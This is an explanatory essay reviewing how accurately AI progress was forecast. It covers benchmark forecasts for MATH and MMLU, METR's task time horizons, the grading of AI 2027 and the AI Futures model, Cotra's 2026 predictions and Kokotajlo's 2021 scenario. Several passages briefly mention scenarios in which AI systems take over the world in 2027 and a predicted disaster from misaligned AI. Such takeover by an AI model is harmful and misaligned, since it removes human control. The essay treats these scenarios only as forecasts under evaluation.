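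Most of the gain came from several changes in how Google trained and used Minerva. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This had raised PaLM's score on an easier set of school mathematics problems by about 40 points. Minerva's web-collection software also kept pages containing formulas, which Google's earlier software had tended to discard. The model then produced many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, because wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt puts the benefit of this majority vote at almost 17 points. The largest version of Minerva scored only 7 points higher than the middle one, despite having nearly nine times as many parameters.

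Producing many solutions takes computation every time someone uses the model, and training compute does not include it. Reasoning models have since used much more computation in this way. Forecasts based on training compute alone will therefore tend to underestimate scores on problems where longer working helps, such as competition mathematics. The error will be smaller on tests of knowledge.

The 2023 results fit this. GPT-4's gain on MMLU came mainly from scale, with no new prompting method. On MATH, there was a net gain of 18 points. Steinhardt attributes about 11 points to a larger and better-trained model and 8 to training GPT-4 on correct step-by-step solutions, with one point lost because it had seen less specialised mathematics than Minerva. These figures are guesses, since OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4. A better way of choosing among the model's answers would have added about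 ten more points, but that result did not count because the researchers had trained on data that the contest's rules excluded.

### Forecasts of other kinds of progress

Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, but results from a larger set of questions suggest that they don't underestimate AI in general. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined where each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. Taken together, the outcomes were spread evenly from the lowest percentiles to the highest, as they should be if a crowd has no bias.

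The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It also overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but by too little to rule out chance. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome often fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast.

Prieto considers the possibility that AI is advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind, then gives reasons to doubt it. Some of the compute questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Six-month paper counts depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon afterwards. On chip prices, the XPT's participants later erred in the opposite direction,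 expecting too little. The benchmark finding is the most secure of the four because it agrees with the Hypermind and XPT results.

The Metaculus crowd was not very accurate on these questions in either direction. Metaculus uses a version of the log score in which higher is better and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all numerical questions on the site. It did no worse on questions that resolved after about two years than on those that resolved within one, which is surprising if the main difficulty is that AI changes quickly. Open Philanthropy had offered prize money for accuracy, so a lack of incentives is not an obvious explanation for the low scores. The questions may just have been harder than usual.

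Forecasters have also overestimated benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% for a programming benchmark on which the best model reached 81%.

### When a benchmark runs out

MATH and MMLU can no longer separate the best models from one another. The best MATH score reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, and leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, higher than the MMLU paper's estimate for experts. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded with a much harder set of 2,500 questions, Humanity's Last Exam.

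When models are close to the maximum score on a benchmark, forecasts look more accurate than they are, because no score can exceed 100%. A forecaster who predicts 90% when the model scores 95% is only five points out, but expected twice as many mistakes as the model made. For the same reason, however much a model improves after reaching 95%, it can gain at most five more points. Finnveden pointed out in 2020 that researchers choose new tests that are hard for current models, so scores start low again on each one and don't form one continuous series. A forecaster who extends each curve to 100% may still not know how much useful work a model with that score could do.

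## Forecasts from the length of tasks that AI can complete

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the working time of a human expert. They call the result a task time horizon. It has no upper limit, unlike a test score, which cannot exceed 100%. Task length here indicates how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents, meaning models connected to software that lets them use tools, usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

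### How METR measures a time horizon

The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The rest take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can mark every answer.

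Professionals with about five years' experience then spent a total of 2,529 hours attempting the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Nobody was timed on 21 of the tasks, so the researchers estimated their lengths.

Next, each AI agent tried each task about eight times. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to the decline:

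probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the horizon. If it was five times shorter for o3, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of 22 minutes and a 20% chance on tasks of a little over nine hours.

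A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

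The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was two seconds. From then until early 2025, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days).

### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to 167 hours, a month of human work. The number of doublings needed is

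log₂(target length ÷ present length)

which is 6.5 from o3's 110 minutes. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's most recent update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites The Information, the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

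| Task length | Doublings from o3 | At 207 days each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 4.4 | October 2027 | August 2026 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 6.5 | December 2028 | March 2027 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 10.1 | January 2031 | April 2028 |

The original central estimate for when AI could complete month-long tasks was somewhat later, mid-2029, because o3 was above the fitted line. Kwa and colleagues also noted that if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would probably fall in 2027 or even late 2026.

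Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Models reached this level about a year earlier than the seven-month doubling time implied, so the original trend was too slow. The faster rate fits much better, but METR estimated it partly from these same models, so the fit doesn't count as a successful forecast.

Nobody could have made such a forecast in 2020 or 2022, because the series did not yet exist. METR wrote the shortest tasks to measure models from before 2023, and tested those models years after their release, using a close substitute for the original GPT-3. Kwa and colleagues checked that the trend for 2023 to 2025, measured without the shortest tasks, agrees with the trend since 2019. This is reassuring, but matching past results is much easier than forecasting. The method's record as a forecast covers less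 than two years.

### Forecasts for 2025

Some researchers had expected a jump in 2025 as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that might have brought the horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. Growth was faster than in earlier years, but there was no sudden leap. Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

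A larger set of forecasts comes from a survey that the group AI Digest opened in December 2024. It asked 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, for the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
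| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These medians are much closer to the actual results than the 2021 forecasts for MATH were. Two are almost exact, and only the one for Cybench, a test of hacking, is far off. Some participants thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on it. The forecasters were less successful at judging danger. OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which they had given only a 30% chance.

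Some of the accuracy may be due to OpenAI announcing o3 soon after the survey opened. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, and people who answered after the announcement could base their forecasts on those scores. The results are also little help in choosing between long-range views, because participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

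### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

The best-known forecast of this period is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written the 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later.

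In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Measured simply in percentage points, that is a rise of 2.5 instead of 13, or about 0.2 of the predicted pace.

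The mean across all 15 predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. But seven of them concerned computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought less informative than direct signs of ability. So they combined the predictions within each category, then combined the categories, which gave 0.58 to 0.66 depending on the method. Their headline figure of "roughly 65%" is near the top of that range.

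To convert the pace into dates, they divided the time from publication to each point in the scenario by 0.65. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, which moves that point to the end of 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they put the scenario's final year between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

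The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve AI 2027 originally published, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer grade for what readers saw at the time. The forecasters judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that personal assistants would struggle to find users while programming agents became valuable. AI 2027 also predicted that one company would lead its rivals by three to nine months, but the gap was at most about two months.

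By July 2026, a preliminary analysis had raised the overall pace to about 75%, and the August grading gave a range of 70–90%. Not all of this increase reflects faster progress, because the August grading left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been one of the worst misses.

### The AI Futures model

The same group built the AI Futures model, released at the end of 2025, to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI system so capable that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The model uses METR's data to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need, then simulates how quickly developers will reach that amount, taking into account the help they get from AI.

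The group's forecasts had moved later during 2025, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for automated programming was 2029. In April he moved it earlier, to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four reasons: METR's revised set of tasks, results from new models, a shorter estimated doubling time, and a lower requirement for an automated coder. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

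The lower requirement shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. That part of the revision came from an impression of one model, which shows a basic difficulty with the method. No time horizon is an obvious endpoint for the forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and noted that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially.

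In August they therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. The threshold is easier to justify in this method, but the current speed-up is harder to measure. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI tools, while Anthropic's employees said AI made them several times faster.

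A much larger revision followed in November, in response to METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration from METR's estimate. In even the fastest version of the model, an acceleration that large had less than a 4% chance.

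This factor implies a far greater speed-up for individual researchers. Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because the computing power for training grows no faster than before. If research labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to improving algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.

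The evidence for such a large revision is narrow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. To get a new date from their model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027, but from a small set of futures to which the model had assigned a low probability. They also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

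They also calculate that the acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027, whereas time horizons seem to have fallen behind the scenario. At the scenario's speed, the 80% horizon would reach about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If the 80% horizon is still a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

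In January 2026, Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this slightly because growth might have sped up.

By March she thought the forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, although she warned that the estimate was noisy. If the longest horizon is now around 40 hours, the outcome is near her 80th percentile, and the forecast missed only moderately.

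She also expected a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, up from 154. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174. The top score had therefore risen by 20 points, rather than the 15 she expected, with seven weeks of the year left.

Cotra made ten further predictions about specific tasks. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed them in August:

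| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2, near a top player's level: not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story: close | A short film of festival quality: not done |
| Making games | A basic two-hour visual novel: probably done | A game as good as a named classic: not done |
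| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: arguably done |

Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied five successes by December, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace, and she found two definite successes and two arguable ones. That count alone hardly supports so precise a figure, so her estimate is better read as a general impression, influenced by how far progress in mathematics had exceeded her forecast.

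Two AI models helped her score the predictions, and several criteria left room for judgement. She pointed out that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work. AI had advanced least on the organising tasks, which involve dealing with many people over weeks.

### How far to trust the trend

Time horizons become harder to measure as they grow, because few tasks are long enough. METR revised its task set in January 2026 with an update called Time Horizon 1.1. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

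The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the slope of the line hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the time people take on each task as uncertain, and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large equals 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by only about four months at the current rate. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope as well, but this has not been tested.

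A straight line also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons while models were crossing that range. It can't explain the growth since April 2025, when o3's time horizon was already well beyond 30 minutes.

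METR's main series covers only technical work. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate benchmark of machine learning problems, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). It puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. A statement that AI can do "twelve-hour tasks" therefore means little unless the kind of task is specified.

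Automatic marking is a more serious limitation. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score, and that all of METR's original tasks could be scored this way. Performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But scores on the messier tasks improved at about the same rate as scores on the less messy ones.

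In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data to estimate that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies.

Part of the gap may come from whose time the companies count. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI measures tasks by the time its own experienced staff need, this difference alone could explain much of the 33-fold gap. Critics have also suggested to Naam that some of the internal tasks were impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. These replies concern the size of the gap more than its growth. If internal horizons are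 growing more slowly, forecasts that apply METR's trend to ordinary research work will give dates that are too early, but four months of data are not enough to tell whether they are.

The trend steepened around 2024, which matters just as much for long forecasts. In the first paper, o3 was already significantly above the long-run line, and Time Horizon 1.1 put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. Some of that change came from the new mix of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so quickly. The 3.6-month figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

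### The measure in late 2026

METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, on which AI did far worse. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kinds of test and was not surprised by the results.

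For forecasts of automated AI research, these weak results may matter more than another doubling of the time horizon. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, and it can take months to learn whether the choice was good. This makes it hard for companies to train models on such decisions and for METR to measure how long people take to make them.

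## Narrative scenarios written in 2021 against the quantitative models

Extending a trend in test scores or time horizons doesn't show which products companies will sell or how people will react to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to forecast such things in his August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. Its admirers think it anticipated language models better than any quantitative forecast of its time.

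### How Kokotajlo wrote it

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, treated it as true, and asked what would most plausibly follow in 2023. He then did the same for each later year. He objected that most stories about the future start from a chosen ending and arrange events to reach it, and he hoped to avoid that by working forwards.

The story came out of a two-day workshop. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) planned for participants to write future histories, criticise the implausible parts of one another's and then revise. One sample criticism was that the US government would surely step in at some point. Kokotajlo also had in mind a request from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, for a scenario that gave world output for every year. Shlegeris admitted he could not write a consistent one himself unless progress was absurdly fast.

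Kokotajlo also found his scenario hard to write. He kept several developments that seemed implausible to him because he could think of nothing better, and he expected events to diverge from the story quickly.

### The scenario year by year

| Year | Claim in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that people enjoy but intellectuals find shallow | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 |
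| 2023 | The largest training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars | About $60 million for the final run; above $100 million by early 2025 |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate passed $2 billion at the end of 2023 |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Controls began in late 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
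| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots stop gaining users quickly | Use kept growing |
| 2024 | AI propaganda is widespread | Not on that scale, as far as anyone can tell |
| 2025 | Models run for longer, in groups, before answering | Happened |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Largely achieved in 2022 |
| 2026 | Assistants become useful after training on games | Useful, but companies trained them on other tasks |
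| 2026 | The internet splits into four political territories | Did not happen |

The best of these predictions concerns how people would use language models. In the scenario, engineers connect several models into what Kokotajlo calls "bureaucracies", in which one model's output becomes another's input. By 2024 some of these systems write notes to themselves as they work, but they lose track of what they are doing and end up producing gibberish. In 2025 developers stop competing over model size and train whole systems to work for longer before answering. This closely resembles how reasoning models and AI agents later developed, and it was an unusual prediction when GPT-3 was the best model available.

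In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the scenario with Kokotajlo early in 2026. Kokotajlo explained that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text can be made to generate it, a model that generates text can write out intermediate steps and search the web, and several such models can check one another's work. He thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

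Collier counts the prediction of training costs above $100 million in 2023 as another success. That is generous if the figure covers only the final run, but more plausible if it covers the whole project, including experiments and salaries. The claim about revenue is safer, because $2 billion a year would have repaid $100 million many times over.

Kokotajlo was wrong about how agents would learn. He expected developers to combine language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s, starting with Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate and betray one another. Cicero, a Diplomacy program from 2022, played well three years earlier than he predicted. But its opponents did not know they were facing a machine, and its developers suspected that people who knew could trick it into giving up its resources. Companies later trained agents on programming, mathematics and web research instead.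 Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done the arithmetic, since processing video is expensive and an assistant that plays Minecraft would bring in little extra money. Skill at games came late, and according to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Claude model first finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over months.

The scenario's largest failure is its forecast about propaganda, which takes up much of the text. Campaigns and governments train models to shift opinion, recommendation systems steer users away from forbidden views, and by 2026 the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia each have their own censored part of the internet. Mormons build a set of conservative services, including email and payments. Kokotajlo had extended a trend from 2021, when technology companies seemed to be moderating more and more in favour of the left, but the companies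 then changed course. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he also thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, since the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish results. Even if he is right about that, the prediction cannot be counted as a success, because nobody can check it. The scenario also refers in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, but Donald Trump won that year.

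Kokotajlo overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He was too cautious about adoption. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts that number in the billions. He also expected no visible effect on world economic growth by 2026.

Kokotajlo expected companies to start by having their chatbots give stock denials of any feelings, then to drop the denials because users would find them boring. He rates this as partly right. The denials became less uniform, but Collier points out that Anthropic seems to have dropped them out of conviction rather than because customers demanded it.

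### How many claims came true

The only systematic count is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (February 2025). The grader listed every statement about 2022 to 2024 that could be read as a prediction and scored each one 0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous or nearly right, and 2 for right.

| Claims about | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
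| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The bottom row adds up the yearly rows. The post's own total line lists 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, with an average of 1.43. Accuracy falls with each year, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the one before. The grader thought the technical claims were more accurate than those about society, and that the scenario was somewhat too cautious about what models could do. It was not cautious enough at the start, since Kokotajlo admits he expected better models by December 2022 than companies had released.

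The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something already well known, to 5, for something with no trend to support it. Multiplying the two scores gave an average of 3.37 out of 10. A review of past futurists had given Isaac Asimov 2.50 on the same scale, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison means little.

One person did the scoring in about an hour, mostly by intuition, with a few quick searches. The forecaster Eli Lifland commented on the scores and prompted several changes, but he did not check them all, and he was by then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Some of the claims are also very vague, such as "The hype is building" for 2022. When the grader had OpenAI's o3-mini repeat the exercise without web access, its scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The model also found two valid predictions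 that the grader had missed.

Individual grades can change on review. The grader was especially impressed by the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. A year later, Collier observed that companies had trained some, and Kokotajlo agreed. The claim also fits badly with the rest of the scenario, where the largest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and "trillions" by 2025.

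Popular praise has gone further than the count supports. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, wrote "He got it all right" in *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing exceptions for propaganda, Diplomacy and the date of the chip controls. He also made the feat sound harder than it was. He put the scenario two years before ChatGPT, but the gap was under 16 months. He described the AI of the time as barely able to add single digits, though GPT-3 reliably added two-digit numbers.

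### Comparison with the biological-anchors model

Cotra's model does not cover chatbots, export controls or what a system would be able to do in 2024. Most of the 35 claims therefore have no counterpart in it and cannot be used to compare Kokotajlo's accuracy with hers.

Both forecasts cover compute, and Kokotajlo started from Cotra's numbers. He wrote in a note to *What 2026 looks like* that he was "basically just using Ajeya's forecast" for cheaper computation and better algorithms. He expected both to improve about 50% faster in the near term than she did, and spending to be slightly lower. In the table, Cotra's figure for the largest training run is calculated from her projections of spending and price.

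| Quantity | Cotra, 2020 | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run by the end of 2024, FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Just over 10²⁶ (Grok-3, released February 2025) |
| Gain in FLOP per dollar, 2020–2025 | 4-fold | 10-fold | 6- to 13-fold |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency, 2020–2025 | About 3-fold | 10-fold | 32- to 243-fold |
| Median date for very capable AI | 2050 | About 2029 | Still open |

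Kokotajlo's scenario and the compute model it drew on did about equally well at forecasting the largest training run. His adjustments to the model's other two trends were improvements, although he still expected far too little algorithmic progress. These results don't show that writing a scenario works better than modelling compute, because the scenario's numbers came from the model.

Cotra had expected email and shopping assistants by 2022, but this prediction was not part of her model. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, people in 2022 only dream of telling an assistant to buy a USB stick, and such assistants start to work in 2026. His timing was more accurate, and he reached it by thinking through why early versions would fail.

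The median dates are two decades apart mainly because the two forecasters disagreed about how much compute very capable AI needs. The scenario's accuracy so far has little bearing on that disagreement. Kokotajlo has said that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI systems take over the world that year, and explosive progress follows by about 2029. He noticed that readers who expected such AI to be more than twenty years away had found the published part about right. He thinks they overlooked where the abilities it described would lead. But they may have been right that useful assistants can arrive long before AI that does its own research. Events up to the end of 2026 fit both views, which differ over what happens in the unpublished part of the story.

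### What a story adds and what it lacks

Writing a story forces the author to put events in order and say how people respond. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had never asked how chatbots would come to describe themselves until he reached that point in the scenario. Writing can also change the author's mind about how likely something is, if each step turns out to make sense or the plot turns out to be incoherent. It helps people who argue about a "fast" or "slow" takeoff understand what the others mean.

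A narrative scenario cannot give a probability, even for the story as a whole. If each of 35 independent claims had an 80% chance of being right, one would expect 28 to be right, but the chance of all 35 being right would be 0.8³⁵, or about 1 in 2,500. The claims in a scenario are not independent, because each year follows from the last, but nobody can say how much that changes the figure.

Kokotajlo's claims also can't be given a proper score, because he never stated probabilities, and the same record could look good or poor depending on them. On the 26 claims that the grader judged clearly right or clearly wrong, his Brier score would be 0.20 if he had given each one 70%. If he had given each 95%, it would be 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. These figures understate his performance in one respect, since many of the claims were specific enough that an ordinary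 reader in 2021 would have put them far below 50%.

A forecast's score also depends on how strictly its date is applied. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review that grades its own forecasts, predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019 because the year had run out, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Kokotajlo predicted the fight over chips two years too late, but reviewers have mostly counted the forecast in his favour. Under the stricter rule, he would lose credit for that claim and the one about Diplomacy.

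### Was one success picked out afterwards?

People talk about this scenario because it did well. If enough people write detailed scenarios, some will look prophetic by chance. Suppose 100 people each had a 2% chance of matching events as closely as Kokotajlo did. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

How much this matters depends on how many comparable scenarios there were, and nobody has a full list. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) mentions two small workshops and posts only some of the stories, with "no particular systematic method" for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios to write. Kokotajlo knew of no other trajectory as detailed as his, and he challenged anyone who held its errors against him to produce their own from 2021 that was as specific and more accurate. There were probably few comparable AI scenarios.

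A much larger collection appeared a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* drew 144 teams, and asked each for at least two events in every year from 2022 to 2045. If every team had filled in every year, that would make nearly 7,000 events, enough for some remarkable hits by luck alone. The entry by dw2 (2022), in *A year-by-year timeline to 2045*, contains one. Submitted on 11 April 2022, it has a major cryptocurrency "stablecoin" collapsing that year with wide repercussions, and TerraUSD collapsed in May. But nearly everything it lists for the next three years failed to happen:

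- In 2023, riots set off by AI-generated fake news kill more than 10,000 people, and the G7 becomes a group of 16 democracies.
- In 2024, an offshoot of ISIS releases an engineered virus.
- In 2025, the US president appoints a cabinet-level Secretary for the Future.

The contest entries are a poor baseline for judging Kokotajlo's scenario, though. The rules required artificial general intelligence to exist by 2040 and no great catastrophe to occur, so contestants had to work backwards from a fixed ending, which he had tried to avoid. The Future of Life Institute told them that "worldbuilding is not prediction".

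A closer comparison is a timeline for 2022 to 2025 that a LessWrong user wrote in 2022 and graded in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025). Of its 31 predictions, 11 got grades in the A range and 11 got a D or an F. The user correctly predicted that companies would replace customer-support staff with AI in 2024 and that students would automate their homework. The user wrongly predicted an AI that could learn almost any computer game by 2023 and a disaster caused by misaligned AI in 2025. The grades are lenient, since one A is for predicting that the sun would rise, and the user lowered another from A to D+ after readers objected. The user thought the main error was expecting everything to move too fast.

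The two timelines also erred in opposite directions on the Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation. The LessWrong user expected AI to fool a random judge for ten minutes in 2022 and believes it could do so by 2025. dw2 expected AI to convince even the firmest critics, a harder test, only in 2033. Evidently, not everyone who wrote down dates in those years got the pace of AI about right.

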